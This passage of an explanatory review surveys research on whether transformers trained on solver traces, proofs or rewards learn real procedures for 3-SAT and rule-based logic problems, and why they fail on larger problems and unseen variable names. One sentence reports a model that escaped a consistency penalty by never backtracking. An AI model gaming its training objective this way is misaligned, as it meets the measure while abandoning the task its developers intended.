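This procedure is bounded by design. The theorem gives a network size that is sufficient, but it doesn't rule out a smaller network or prove that every transformer must be bounded in the same way. Pan and colleagues also cite earlier proofs that transformers with a chain of thought can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Those constructions need at least one token for every step of the machine, whereas Pan and colleagues' construction handles all the clauses in a single pass.

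### Half a million traces

To find out whether training would produce a similar network, Pan and colleagues generated three kinds of formula:

- In the paired set, each satisfiable formula has an unsatisfiable partner that differs from it in a single token.
- In the random set, each clause is random and the formulas have no partners.
- In the skewed set, some literals are more common than others, and each variable appears more often with one sign than with the other.

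All the formulas have between 4.1 and 4.4 clauses per variable, close to the threshold where this ratio no longer predicts whether a formula is satisfiable. Each kind of formula has two training sets, one with 6 to 10 variables per formula and the other with 11 to 15. Each of the six sets contains 500,000 formulas, half of them satisfiable, with a solver's trace for each formula.

Pan and colleagues trained Llama-architecture models with 70 or 160 million parameters to predict the trace but not the formula. They scored the verdict and, separately, whether every token in the trace was a valid DPLL step. The models could choose their assumptions and the order of their deductions, so they didn't have to reproduce the solver's trace. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of correct verdicts and the second is the percentage of fully correct traces.

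| Trained on | Variables | Tested on paired | Tested on random | Tested on skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | 6–10 | 99.88 / 98.50 | 99.96 / 99.40 | 99.96 / 99.38 |
| Random | 6–10 | 99.99 / 97.33 | 100.00 / 99.04 | 100.00 / 99.16 |
| Skewed | 6–10 | 99.99 / 88.72 | 100.00 / 93.12 | 99.99 / 97.72 |
| Paired | 11–15 | 99.82 / 98.66 | 99.11 / 98.56 | 99.41 / 97.02 |
| Random | 11–15 | 99.89 / 97.57 | 99.75 / 97.99 | 99.74 / 95.98 |
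| Skewed | 11–15 | 99.81 / 86.06 | 99.55 / 91.70 | 99.48 / 91.51 |

Every verdict score is at least 99%, whichever formulas the model trained on. In the same kind of test, BERT, which answered in one pass, fell almost to chance on SimpleLogic. The paired formulas are especially informative because, like the pairs of Selsam and colleagues, they give a model almost nothing useful to count.

The traces are less reliable than the verdicts. The model trained on skewed formulas with 11 to 15 variables gave the right verdict on 99.81% of paired formulas, but only 86.06% of its traces were valid throughout. So on nearly 14% of the formulas, it reached the right verdict with at least one invalid step. The verdict can still be right after an invalid step. If a formula is unsatisfiable, an unjustified deduction can skip part of the search, but that part contains no solution to miss. If it is satisfiable,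 the model may still find a solution by chance.

These errors also depend on the generator. With 6 to 10 variables, the model trained on skewed formulas wrote valid traces for 97.72% of skewed formulas but only 88.72% of paired ones. Models trained on paired formulas wrote valid traces for at least 97% of formulas on every test. A plausible reason for the gap is that skewed formulas give less practice with some kinds of step, but Pan and colleagues did not break the errors down by type.

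The three generators are also fairly similar, since they all produce random three-literal clauses with nearly the same ratio of clauses to variables. Formulas from practical applications, or ones designed to defeat a particular search strategy, could expose errors that these tests miss.

### The fall beyond the training sizes

Pan and colleagues then tested the same models on formulas with 4 to 20 variables. The models' accuracy fell sharply on formulas with more variables than any in training, while the hand-built network stayed at 100%. They concluded that the models had not learned a general method for SAT.

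Neither unfamiliar variable names nor the greater length of the traces is enough to explain the fall on larger formulas. Pan and colleagues shuffled the variables' numbers during training, so even a model trained on ten-variable formulas had seen all 20 variable names. Longer traces do offer more chances to make a mistake, but the error rate per step must also have risen. The model trained on paired formulas with 11 to 15 variables wrote 98.66% of its traces on such formulas without an error. At the same error rate per step, about 95% of traces four times as long would still be correct.

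That could happen because the model learned operations that work only for the trained sizes, as in the hand-built network, or because the longer text put tokens at positions not covered in training. A formula with 15 variables takes up to 264 tokens, and one with 20 takes at least 328. Accuracy alone can't show which explanation is right.

Scores on large formulas can also fall below 50%, even though the question is yes-or-no, because a model that reaches its 850-token limit without a verdict, for example by searching in circles, is marked wrong. Length is a problem for traces in general. *Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trained models on program-written steps for SAT formulas with 8 to 20 variables, and marked some evaluations as infeasible because the text would have exceeded the model's context.

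That study's training data also illustrate why the paired formulas matter. For each satisfiable formula, the program picked an assignment and then wrote clauses consistent with it, but it drew the unsatisfiable formulas at random. With three literals per clause, the chosen assignment rules out one of the eight possible sign patterns, and any given literal is true in four of the remaining seven. Each variable therefore tends to appear more often with the sign that matches the chosen assignment. This imbalance could help a model guess both whether a formula is satisfiable and good values to try.

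### Written steps on rule puzzles

Pan and colleagues compared their results with the BERT experiments on SimpleLogic, which used different problems and a different kind of model. Two other studies added written steps to SimpleLogic itself, so their results are more direct evidence of what the steps change.

In *Reasoning in Transformers*, Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) compared three models of similar size. The first was BERT, trained on answers alone as before. The second was BART, a transformer that can generate text, trained to write a whole proof followed by the verdict. The third, also a BART, worked one step at a time, choosing a rule to apply given the problem and the facts known so far. An ordinary program then checked the rule, added its conclusion to the facts and passed the updated problem back to the model. The table gives percent accuracy on RP, the problems with randomly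 drawn rules, and LP, the problems built around preassigned truth values.

| Trained on, tested on | Answer only | Whole proof | Single steps with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP, RP | 98.5 | 84.5 | 99.99 |
| RP, LP | 84.7 | 75.2 | 99.99 |
| LP, LP | 98.6 | 93.9 | 99.98 |
| LP, RP | 75.0 | 80.6 | 99.87 |

Although this model wrote whole proofs, it still relied on the number of rules as a shortcut to the answer. When Enström and colleagues trained it on RP data in which that number no longer predicted the answer, its accuracy on LP rose from 75.2% to 83.2%.

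The whole-proof model trained on LP failed differently, recognising only 3% of the provable queries on RP problems of depth 6. It still scored 76.5%, because about three quarters of the queries at that depth are unprovable and it nearly always answered "false". Enström and colleagues see this as another shortcut, since the share of unprovable queries grows with depth. The results would also fit a proof search that stops too early, since the model recognised every provable query up to depth 1, 74% at depth 2 and 35% at depth 3, and almost never called an unprovable query true.

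The model that wrote single steps did almost perfectly on every test, but comparing it with the whole-proof model changes several things at once. The whole-proof model learned backward chaining, which starts from the query and works back to the facts, while the single-step model learned forward chaining. Splitting the proofs into steps also produced almost four million training examples, many more than there were problems. The checking program also tracked the known facts and rejected invalid rules, so the network didn't have to.

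Over 99% of the single-step model's proofs had no faulty or missing steps. Its most common error was to write a rule that wasn't in the problem, often by leaving out a premise or replacing a word with a synonym, such as "courageous" for "fearless". Occasionally it proved that someone was "adorable" and output this as a proof that they were "cute". These mistakes come from BART's earlier training on ordinary text, where swapping synonyms is usually harmless. The checker can catch an invented rule, but the network determines when to stop. If it answers "false" while a rule can still be applied, nothing catches the error.

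### Keeping the facts in writing

In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) got nearly the same accuracy without a checker. They trained a text-generating transformer on RP problems, with or without forward-chaining traces. When trained with traces, it scored 100% on RP and 99.9% on LP, a generator not used in training. When trained without them, it did much worse on both.

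The format of their traces may explain why this worked when Enström and colleagues' whole proofs did not. After each step, the trace repeats the full list of known facts. If the facts are B and C and one rule is "if B, then E", the model writes out the rule, records E as new and then lists B, C and E. To choose the next rule, it needs only the latest list and the rules in the problem. This list serves the same purpose as the checking program's memory, although the model can still copy it incorrectly.

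Pan and colleagues' traces likewise copy the surviving assignments after each backtrack, and the abandoned attempts also stay in the trace. This raises the separate question of whether a model decides from the present state alone, which *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) studies.

On SimpleLogic, a trace helps if it makes each prediction easy. A transformer that answers at once must carry out up to six rounds of forward chaining in a single pass, and counting the rules is an easier way to guess the answer. Counting gains it little when it only has to find one applicable rule. The whole-proof model shows that having a proof somewhere in the training text is not enough.

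### Why 99.9% is not exact

György and colleagues do not consider 99.9% a success, because they argue that the goal for deduction should be exact learning, a term from the computer scientist Dana Angluin's work in the 1980s. Exact learning requires the right answer on every valid input, whereas ordinary machine learning tries to make errors rare on average for inputs drawn from some distribution. For a yes-or-no problem, this is the same standard a decision procedure must meet. It is also equivalent to doing well on every possible generator, since some generator could produce only the problems the model gets wrong.

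A learner can have a low average error and still make an important mistake. Suppose it has to compare two 32-bit numbers, and the right rule is either "the left number is greater" or "the left number is at least as great". The two rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in 4.3 billion random pairs. Until the learner sees such a pair, it can't determine from its data which rule is right.

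György and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If two candidate rules disagree on a share ε of the training distribution, then with fewer than

1 / (2ε)

examples, every learner has at least a 25% chance of failing to identify the right one, for at least one of the two rules. The reason is that such a small sample has at least an even chance of containing no case on which the rules disagree. The learner can then only guess, and for one of the rules its guess is wrong at least half the time. In the example with 32-bit numbers, the limit is about 2.1 billion examples.

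The theorem applies directly to random logic problems, because a wrong rule can agree with the right one on almost everything a generator produces. Traces can help, since two methods that nearly always give the same verdict may take different steps to reach it. But traces don't remove the problem, because some situations in a search may be so rare that half a million traces contain almost no examples of them.

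Choosing the examples deliberately could help much more. György and colleagues study linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. They prove that with d binary inputs, at most 2d + 2 well-chosen examples are enough to teach any target exactly to a learner that draws the boundary as far as possible from the examples on both sides. Comparing two 32-bit numbers involves 64 binary inputs, so 130 examples would be enough. The right examples depend on both the learner and the target, and they expect the sets to be larger, and perhaps infeasible to compute, for more powerful learners such as transformers.

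A transformer that starts with a correct procedure may still lose it in training. György and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Guy Van den Broeck, one of the researchers behind SimpleLogic. He set a transformer's parameters so that it solved a logic problem exactly, then trained it further on examples of that problem. The training could destroy the exact solution. Predicting the next token well on average is a different objective from being right every time, and training for it can move the parameters away from an exact method.

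One can reasonably object to making exactness the goal, because nobody can test a large network on every input and a model that errs once in a billion cases may be good enough for most purposes. György and colleagues reply that the goal can guide the design of training methods even when nobody can verify that a model has reached it, and that rare errors matter more as systems gain more freedom to act.

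A model can also guide a conventional solver, which still guarantees correctness. *Boolean Satisfiability via Imitation Learning* (2025) trains a model on an expert solver's choices, leaving out those the solver later undid. The model then suggests which variable a standard conflict-driven clause learning solver should try next. This reduced the number of deductions the solver needed. A bad suggestion slows the search, but the solver still checks every conflict itself, so the model doesn't need to learn the decision procedure.

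### Rewarding the answer instead of supplying the steps

Training on traces requires a solver whose steps the model can imitate, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a program that checks answers. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program scores each one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. SAT suits this method because checking an assignment is easy. Two studies from 2025 tested whether the gains extend beyond the training problems.

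In *SATURN*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on formulas that became harder as the models improved. The smaller model started on formulas with five variables and five three-literal clauses. The researchers then tested both models on 100 formulas at each of ten harder levels that were not used in training. The chance of at least one correct assignment in three attempts rose from 10.1% to 24.2% for the smaller model and from 36.1% to 64.2% for the larger one.

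These are real gains on harder problems, although the smaller model started from a very low base. A random assignment satisfies five random three-literal clauses about half the time ((7/8)^5 ≈ 0.51). Before training, the smaller model did worse than guessing on such formulas, solving only 36.7% in a single attempt, and after training it solved 70.3%. The larger model's results at its own starting level are more impressive. With five variables and 13 clauses, where a random guess succeeds about 18% of the time, it went from 53.9% to 89.5%.

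Zhao, Li and colleagues (*SATQuest*, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on formulas with 3 to 8 variables. Their test formulas had up to 16 variables, and they report that accuracy improved on formulas larger than any in training. The test set also included the smaller sizes, so the overall improvement doesn't measure the gain on larger formulas alone.

Training had used the usual logical symbols, but they also tested the model on the same kinds of problem in two other formats. One was DIMACS, the standard format for SAT solvers, which uses numbers for variables, a minus sign for "not" and a 0 to end each clause, so "x₁ or not-x₂ or x₃" becomes "1 −2 3 0". The other turned each clause into a short story about someone's favourite cookies. Training improved the model's performance very little in either format. On DIMACS problems, the model often wrote long but flawed arguments.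 Zhao and colleagues had found earlier that reasoning models working directly in DIMACS tended to misread the "or" in clauses or confuse a variable with its negation.

A decision procedure for SAT shouldn't depend on the formula's notation. The failure shows that the model couldn't reliably translate a new notation into the one it was trained on. But it may still have had a search method and applied it correctly to clauses it had parsed incorrectly.

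Neither study trained a model to recognise unsatisfiable formulas, so the gains don't show that a model can decide satisfiability. The same limit applies to Hahn and colleagues' formulas. Liu and colleagues used only satisfiable formulas. Zhao and colleagues trained separate models to find a satisfying assignment and to satisfy as many clauses as possible, but none to decide whether a formula is satisfiable. Rewarding a one-word answer of "unsatisfiable" would not by itself teach a model to decide this, since it could earn the reward by guessing.

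### From shortcut to bounded procedure

For problems of the sizes seen in training, there is strong evidence that training on written steps can replace a shortcut with a procedure. On SimpleLogic, a model trained on problems from one generator solved nearly all the problems from the other. On 3-SAT, models gave opposite answers to formulas that differed in one token, and most of their traces were valid when checked step by step. No known shortcut based on a count or ratio would produce these results.

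The models still learn the procedure in the traces only approximately. The strict definition of a bounded procedure allows no wrong verdicts within the trained sizes. The looser standard for trained networks allows scattered errors but not systematic ones, and the models trained on paired formulas come close to meeting it. The model trained on skewed formulas is harder to classify because its verdicts are almost always right, but it makes invalid steps more often on formulas from another generator.

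Training on traces helped much less with larger formulas. The solver that wrote the traces uses the same few rules whether a formula has six variables or six thousand. From half a million demonstrations, the models learned a method that worked on different formulas but failed on those only slightly larger than the ones in the training set.

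## Does a model trained on search records decide from the present state or from the past?

A trace of a backtracking search, like those Pan and colleagues used, keeps the abandoned attempts, which a model can use when choosing its next step. But whether to continue or backtrack depends only on the current state: the values assigned so far, what follows from them, and which alternatives the search has already tried. Two searches that reach the same state by different routes should therefore make the same decision.

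In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether transformers trained on search traces choose their next action from the present state alone. Ordinary transformers were also influenced by the history. On 3-SAT, their preferred next action changed in more than a quarter of cases when only the history differed.

### One search, three decisions

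The paper's example has three variables, here called x, y and z, and four clauses:

- x or y or z
- not-x or not-y
- not-x or y or not-z
- x or not-y or not-z

| Step | Choice | What follows | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x true | The second clause forces y to be false | Continue |
| 2 | z true | The third clause has no true literal | Turn back |
| 3 | z false | Every clause has a true literal | Stop, solved |

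Complete unit propagation would have avoided the conflict, because x true and y false already force z to be false through the third clause. The example stops propagating early so that it includes a conflict to backtrack from.

The search could also have assumed y false first and x true second. It would then have reached the same values as after step 1, and making z true would again have violated the third clause. The right decision is to turn back, regardless of the order of the first two assignments.

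### How much the software does

In this search, the transformer only picks a variable and a value and decides when to backtrack. Ordinary software does the unit propagation, detects contradictions, writes out the resulting state, and returns the search to the right earlier choice after a conflict. When Phua and colleagues removed this software and gave the models only the raw formula, the models solved almost nothing.

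The decision to backtrack is also the easier of two kinds, because the model only has to react to a contradiction that propagation has already exposed. The harder kind is recognising a dead end before any contradiction appears, and separate networks trained to do that brought no benefit.

The main model has six layers and about 6 million parameters. It trained on 5,000 solver traces containing about 150,000 decisions. The SAT formulas have 50 variables and 4.0 clauses per variable, a little below the threshold. The generator builds each test formula around a chosen solution, so every test formula is satisfiable and the experiments measure only the search for a solution.

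These formulas are not hard. A program that picked variables at random and backtracked only when it reached a contradiction solved all of them with the same software. A low score therefore suggests a poorly run search.

The other three tasks also involve backtracking. In graph colouring, the model gives each of 30 nodes one of four colours so that no two connected nodes share a colour. In Blocks World, a standard planning problem, it rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order. In parsing, it works out the structure of an expression and backtracks when a grammar rule fails.

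### Facts scattered through the record

A model can fail to use the current state because no single part of the record contains all of it. Phua and colleagues studied this on the simpler task of listing a tree's nodes in the order a search visits them.

Transformers learned breadth-first search much faster than depth-first search. A breadth-first search visits the tree level by level and keeps a queue of nodes to visit next. If the trace includes the queue, the model can read the next node from it. A depth-first search follows one branch to its end before returning to the parent, and it may leave the parent only after visiting all its children. In a plain trace, the visits to those children are scattered throughout, so the model has to find each one.

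If a decision requires k facts and the model retrieves each one correctly with probability r, independently of the others, it retrieves them all with probability

r^k.

With r = 0.99, for example, the formula predicts 96% accuracy for four children, 53% for 64 and 28% for 128. Phua and colleagues tested it on trees with one root and k leaves, estimating r from the models trained with four leaves. Accuracy at larger k followed the predicted decay until k = 128, where it deviated.

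The formula is only part of the explanation. With enough training, a model using the plain trace reached 99.9% accuracy even with 64 leaves. The same accuracy per fact should give 99.8% with 128 leaves, but models got only about 1.6% of those cases entirely right, even with extra memory tokens that had helped at 64. Phua and colleagues attribute this to correlated errors and to the difficulty of learning to combine so many scattered facts.

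The proposed remedy, called localization, rewrites the trace so that each step lists the children already visited. This gave nearly perfect accuracy at every size but made the traces much longer. With 64 leaves, a trace grew from 455 tokens to 7,402. For SAT, each step instead lists the variables still under consideration and marks each as true, false or unassigned after propagation.

György and colleagues' forward-chaining traces repeated the list of known facts after every step and had the same advantage. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) uses a similar format for search in unknown spaces, listing all unvisited states at each step to make training easier.

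### The path taken as a cue

Even when the current state is written out locally, a model can still use earlier steps to predict the next one. Those steps remain in the text, and in solver traces they correlate with what the solver does next. Training rewards any method that predicts the next token well, including one that relies partly on past steps. Phua and colleagues call this reliance history entanglement.

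Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns from an expert's recorded actions, had already described a simple case of deciding from the past. When the expert's successive actions are similar, the program can do well in training by repeating the previous action, but it then does worse when it has to act for itself and respond to what it observes. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

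To keep earlier steps from influencing the transformer's decisions, Phua and colleagues changed its attention mask. Their mask, Selective State Attention, lets each step attend only to the problem statement and its own text. Position numbers can also restart at every step, so a step's place in the record makes no difference. The mask adds no parameters and leaves the training data and objective unchanged.

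With both changes, two histories that lead to the same written state for the same problem produce exactly the same scores, whatever the network has learned. In the first layer, each vector in the current step depends only on the problem and that step's text. Every later layer combines only vectors with this property, so the final scores also depend only on the problem and that text. The scores can still lead to a wrong decision.

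### With and without the record

Phua and colleagues ran each SAT model in two ways. In one, the record kept growing, as in training. In the other, the software deleted all earlier steps and gave the model only the problem and the current state. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The last four rows come from tests of how well the result extends to other tasks and sizes.

| Task | Ordinary attention | Masked attention |
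|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT, full record | 16.5 | 28.9 |
| 3-SAT, current state only | 4.8 | 93.4 |
| Graph colouring, 30 nodes | 69.9 | 98.3 |
| Graph colouring, 50 nodes | 0.2 | 96.2 |
| Blocks World, 5 blocks | 8.7 | 50.7 |
| Blocks World, 7 blocks | 5.2 | 16.1 |

In parsing, the masked model succeeded every time, with or without the record, while the ordinary model did much worse without it.

The masked SAT model scored only 28.9% with the full record, even though the mask hides the earlier steps. Phua and colleagues attribute the gap to length generalization, because a long record puts the current step at positions that did not occur in training. The token limit probably matters too, since about 70% of these attempts used all 4,096 tokens without reaching a solution. On graph colouring, raising the limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens increased the masked model's score from 69.5% to 97% in a single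 training run, but left the ordinary model at 68.5%.

The ordinary model failed without the record even though it had enough information and capacity to succeed. When Phua and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer on 100,000 separate states, each with its correct action, it solved 93.0% of the formulas. A small feed-forward network that received the state as a list of features solved 99.2%. The ordinary transformer, trained on whole records, did not learn the rule even though it is easy to learn from states alone.

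### Same state, different history

Deleting the record also gives the ordinary model a kind of input it never saw in training, where a late state directly follows the problem statement. For a fairer test, Phua and colleagues collected pairs of searches that had reached the same state by different routes, gave the model each history in turn, and compared its preferred next actions.

The ordinary model's top action was the same in both members of 71.4% of 28,420 SAT pairs and 89.1% of 458 graph-colouring pairs. The masked model's top action was the same in every pair, as the proof requires. Phua and colleagues report this test only for these two tasks.

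In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) had earlier used same-state tests on other problems. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi routes in Manhattan. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal, but when two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination, the models often allowed different continuations. On a score for this consistency, where 1 is perfect, a model trained on shortest routes got 0.10 and one trained on random routes got 0.50. Replacing 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with other legal turns reduced its share of valid routes from 99% to about two thirds.

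Vafa and colleagues found the same inconsistency in a small logic puzzle about three people and three seats. GPT-4, an older model, solved every puzzle whose clues allowed a single seating. But it scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it accepted the same further statements after different sets of clues that left the same seatings possible.

Disagreement is not always an error in SAT, because several variables may be equally good choices. Phua and colleagues therefore tested the decision to turn back separately, on 1,314 states, 113 of which contained an exposed contradiction. The ranking score below is the probability that a model rates turning back as more likely in a randomly chosen state with a contradiction than in one without. Chance is 0.5.

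| Model and input | Ranking score | Turned back wrongly | Missed contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full record | 0.944 | 2.9% | 51.0% |
| Ordinary, current state only | 0.772 | 2.7% | 98.6% |
| Masked, either input | 0.904 | 9.2% | 53.6% |

With the full record, the ordinary model was slightly better than the masked one. Using the past did no visible harm as long as the record looked as it had in training. Without the record, the ordinary model missed almost every contradiction, even though the written state still contained the information needed to detect them. This behavior fits a shortcut learned from the trace, which records the route the solver took. The experiments don't show which features of the route mattered.

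*Position* (2025), which argues against treating intermediate tokens as a model's reasoning, describes a related difference between imitating a record of a procedure and following the procedure. Transformers trained on correct traces of A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, were still not guaranteed to write valid traces on new mazes.

### Why missing half the contradictions is tolerable

The masked model missed more than half of the exposed contradictions in this test, yet it solved 93.4% of the formulas. A search that misses a contradiction wastes time in a dead branch but can still turn back later. Turning back from a good state is much worse, because it may permanently discard the solution.

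Phua and colleagues added random errors to an exact checker to compare the effects of missing dead ends and rejecting good states. The search still solved every formula when the checker missed half of all dead ends, but it solved only 55.9% when the checker wrongly rejected 20% of good states.

Wrong rejections compound. If a path to a solution passes through M good states and the checker rejects each with probability α, the path survives with probability

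(1 − α)^M.

For α = 0.1 and M = 20, this is about 12%. But the search solved 88.6% of formulas at that error rate, because most have more than one path to a solution. The masked model can therefore score high despite its 9.2% rate of wrong rejections. In a smaller comparison on 30-variable formulas, with one training run per model, the ordinary model wrongly labeled 35.5% of the satisfiable formulas as unsatisfiable, while the masked model mislabeled none of them.

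The history also affected which variables the ordinary model chose. Even with an exact checker deciding when to backtrack, it solved only 46.3% of the 50-variable formulas on average, with large differences between training runs, while the masked model solved all of them.

### Neither remedy works alone

Masking is harmful if the current step leaves out part of the state. Phua and colleagues removed the variables' values from each step, so a model could recover them only from earlier steps. With the full record, the masked model solved 4.7% of the formulas and the ordinary model 18.2%. The results were similar when each step contained a simplified version of the formula instead of the values. In principle that version carries the same information, but the model would have had to work out which variables were forced.

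Stating the values without masking was not enough either, since the ordinary model solved only 4.8% of formulas from the current state. Randomly removing half of the earlier steps during training did not help. The resulting model solved 24.8% of formulas with the full record and 3.8% without it. Another method penalised the model for giving different answers to the same state, but the model avoided the penalty with a useless policy of never turning back.

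### Clearing the history of larger models

Changing the attention mask is impractical for most pretrained language models. Phua and colleagues suggest that a program could instead clear the context before each decision and supply only the problem and the current state, but they leave testing this to future work.

Some evidence from other tasks supports the idea. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model makes more mistakes when its own earlier mistakes remain in the context. Keeping only the most recent turns helped Google's Gemma 3 12B carry out a long task for more steps, though that task did not depend on anything in the earlier turns. The problem may be smaller for reasoning models, since *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites evidence that the effect disappears when models think before they answer.

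Replacing a model's history with an inaccurate one can reduce accuracy. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied language models that act through software tools. They stopped a task after a model had stored a wrong value, edited the model's history and let another model continue. Adding a truthful note about the mistake raised the share of remaining items that the second model got right to 66%, from 51% with a note that contained no information. Rewriting the history as if the first model had stored the correct value, while leaving the wrong one in place, lowered the share from 50% to 44%. In the SAT experiments, software computed the current state exactly at every step, whereas a language model summarising its own progress could get it wrong.

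## Does what is learned carry over to larger problems and new symbols?

A decision procedure works on problems of every size, whatever names their variables have. Pan and colleagues' 3-SAT models did not meet this standard, since their accuracy dropped on formulas with only a few more variables than in training. Test problems can have more variables than training problems, need deeper proofs, take more symbols to write down, or use names that the model has never processed. These changes usually occur together, so an experiment has to separate them to show which one a model can't handle.

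### More variables and longer formulas

Vompa and Tammet trained networks on SimpleLogic problems with up to 30 variables and depth 6, then tested them on problems with up to 60 variables, up to depth 12, or both. All the variable names came from the same list of 150, so the larger problems contained no unfamiliar names.

Training their eight-layer network to write out the steps as a parallel task helped it answer in one pass more than any other change did. The table shows how many percentage points this added to accuracy on LP problems, averaged over variants of the network.

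| | Depth up to 6 | Depth 7 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 variables | 18.9 | 5.3 |
| Up to 60 variables | 15.4 | 0.6 |

Most of the gain remained when the test went up to 60 variables, although that test also includes smaller problems. Much less remained on deeper problems. A likely reason is that extra variables lengthen the input but not the chain of deductions. If each layer performs one round of forward chaining, eight layers are enough for depth 6 but not for depth 12. In 3-SAT, extra variables also enlarge the search, which may be why Pan and colleagues' models performed so badly when variables were added.

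Hahn and colleagues' propositional experiment is the cleanest test of length alone, because none of its formulas has more than five variables. Accuracy fell by about ten percentage points on formulas longer than those in training. Accuracy was lower still without tree positional encodings, so part of the difficulty was tracking where the symbols were.

### Deeper proofs

An early test of proof depth used stories about families. In one, Florence is Gregorio's sister, Gregorio is Natasha's brother, and Natasha is Betty's granddaughter. The model has to work out that Florence is Betty's granddaughter, which takes two steps if each step combines two facts. A story at level k has k facts, so the answer takes k − 1 steps.

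In *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*, Gontier, Reddy and colleagues (2020) trained small transformers on 300,000 stories at levels 2, 4 and 6, and tested them at every level from 2 to 10. With simply worded stories, most models did well at levels 3 and 5 but struggled from level 7 up.

Unfamiliar facts or steps can't explain the difference. Every fact in the test stories also occurred in training. Between 52% and 59% of the individual proof steps did too, both at levels 3 and 5 and at levels 7 to 10.

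Some of the models wrote a proof before answering, but this did not help them with longer stories. A model trained to answer directly tended to do better, probably because the written proofs were often invalid for story lengths missing from training. Even when the researchers supplied the correct proof, which contains the answer, accuracy fell as the stories got longer. Gontier and colleagues suspect that the models had learned where in the text to find the answer, and that in longer stories it appeared in an unfamiliar place.

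Written steps helped more in Vompa and Tammet's experiments, where networks handled depths beyond 6 better with a chain of thought than without one. The two studies differ in too many ways to say exactly why.

Deep proofs can also be hard for a pretrained model. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) tests Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, after training it on 4,500 problems with proofs. The test included ProofWriter, a standard collection of rule problems in English. An answer counted only if the premises cited in the proof were enough to establish it. Beyond depth 1, the model met this standard on at most 8% of the ProofWriter problems. Depth may not be the only cause, because these problems did not come from the generator used for the training problems.

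### Names the model has never seen

Renaming a variable throughout a problem doesn't change the logic, but it gives the transformer a different token. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when that token never occurred in training.

They generated random definite-clause problems with up to 20 variables and 40 rules, and trained ten-layer transformers to write out forward chaining before answering. They varied the diversity of names by drawing them from lists of 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600 tokens. Another 100 tokens never appeared in training. Each test had 2,048 problems, in which either no name, only the query's name, or every name was new.

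All the models did well with familiar names, but the standard transformer failed even when only the query's name was new. In its written steps, it skipped the new name or replaced it with a familiar one. For example, given the fact "enchanting" and a rule from "enchanting" to the new name, it wrote that "enchanting" implies "perfect". It then failed to prove the query and answered "no".

One cause is that training teaches a model never to write the unused tokens, because they are never the right next token. Lazić and colleagues therefore added attention heads that can copy a token's vector straight from the input to the output. This fixed the problem for a single new name when training included enough different names. Models trained on 600 or more names learned to copy the new name early on, but only the one trained on 9,600 still did so at the end of training. Copying did not help when every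 name was new.

The other cause is that the vectors of unused tokens become nearly identical. These models use the same vector to represent a token in the input and to score it as a possible output. Lazić and colleagues prove that, under plain gradient descent, one training step multiplies the distance between two unused tokens' vectors by at most

1 − ηλ + ηr²p.

Here η is the step size, λ the strength of weight decay, r the maximum length of the network's final vector, and p the highest probability that the model gives either token on any training example. As the model learns not to write these tokens, p approaches zero. Once r²p is smaller than λ, every step brings the vectors closer together. The model can then no longer distinguish between new variables.

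The proof needs weight decay, but in experiments with AdamW, the usual training method for transformers, the vectors of unused tokens became similar even without it. A plausible reason is that training lowers these tokens' scores in much the same way, which pushes their vectors in the same direction.

Lazić and colleagues tried two remedies. They either froze every token's vector at its random starting value or replaced the vectors with new random ones every 100 steps so that the model could not learn to depend on them. The table gives the results when every name in the problem was new.

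| Token vectors | Standard transformer | With copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Trained as usual | Fails | Fails |
| Frozen | Works | Works better, or with fewer training names |
| Reset throughout training | Works with enough training names | Works |
| Reset for the first 10,000 of 50,000 steps | Fails once the resets stop | Works with at least 600 training names |

Freezing the vectors let the models reason with new names, even though it didn't change the problems or the written steps. So a model that fails on new names may still have learned a general method of deduction, but be unable to tell the variables apart or write them down.

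Freezing made small transformers noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so it is not a practical remedy for general language models. But the collapse does occur in these models. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens reserved for later use. In the smallest model, the average cosine similarity between the reserved tokens' vectors is 0.78 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the largest model, the figure for reserved tokens is only 0.24. When Lazić and colleagues trained the smallest model on logic problems, it reached about 90% accuracy within 500 steps if the variables were letters or adjectives, but took about 5,000 steps with the reserved tokens.

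The collapse doesn't happen when names are made of several familiar tokens. This may be why GPT-5 solved every problem with random strings as names in Roy and colleagues' test. Small models still have trouble with such names when they are longer than those in training. Models trained on names of up to two or three tokens tended to shorten longer ones, which can turn two different variables into one.

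### Running the same layer again

Every round of forward chaining is the same operation, but an ordinary transformer has separate parameters for each layer, so it has to learn the operation several times. A looped transformer applies the same layer, or block of layers, repeatedly, and can run for longer on a harder problem without new parameters.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested whether learning carries over to new combinations of facts stored in a network's parameters. For instance, to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model must recall that John Lennon performed it and then that his spouse was Yoko Ono. They trained networks on 40,000 invented facts and on two-step questions that combined 95% of those facts. The test questions combined only the remaining 5%.

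A four-layer network succeeded when applied twice, after long training. It failed completely when applied once, as did an ordinary eight-layer network. Kohli and colleagues explain that an ordinary network may store a fact only in its early layers, where the second step can't use it. A looped network reuses the same layers, so the same facts are available on every pass.

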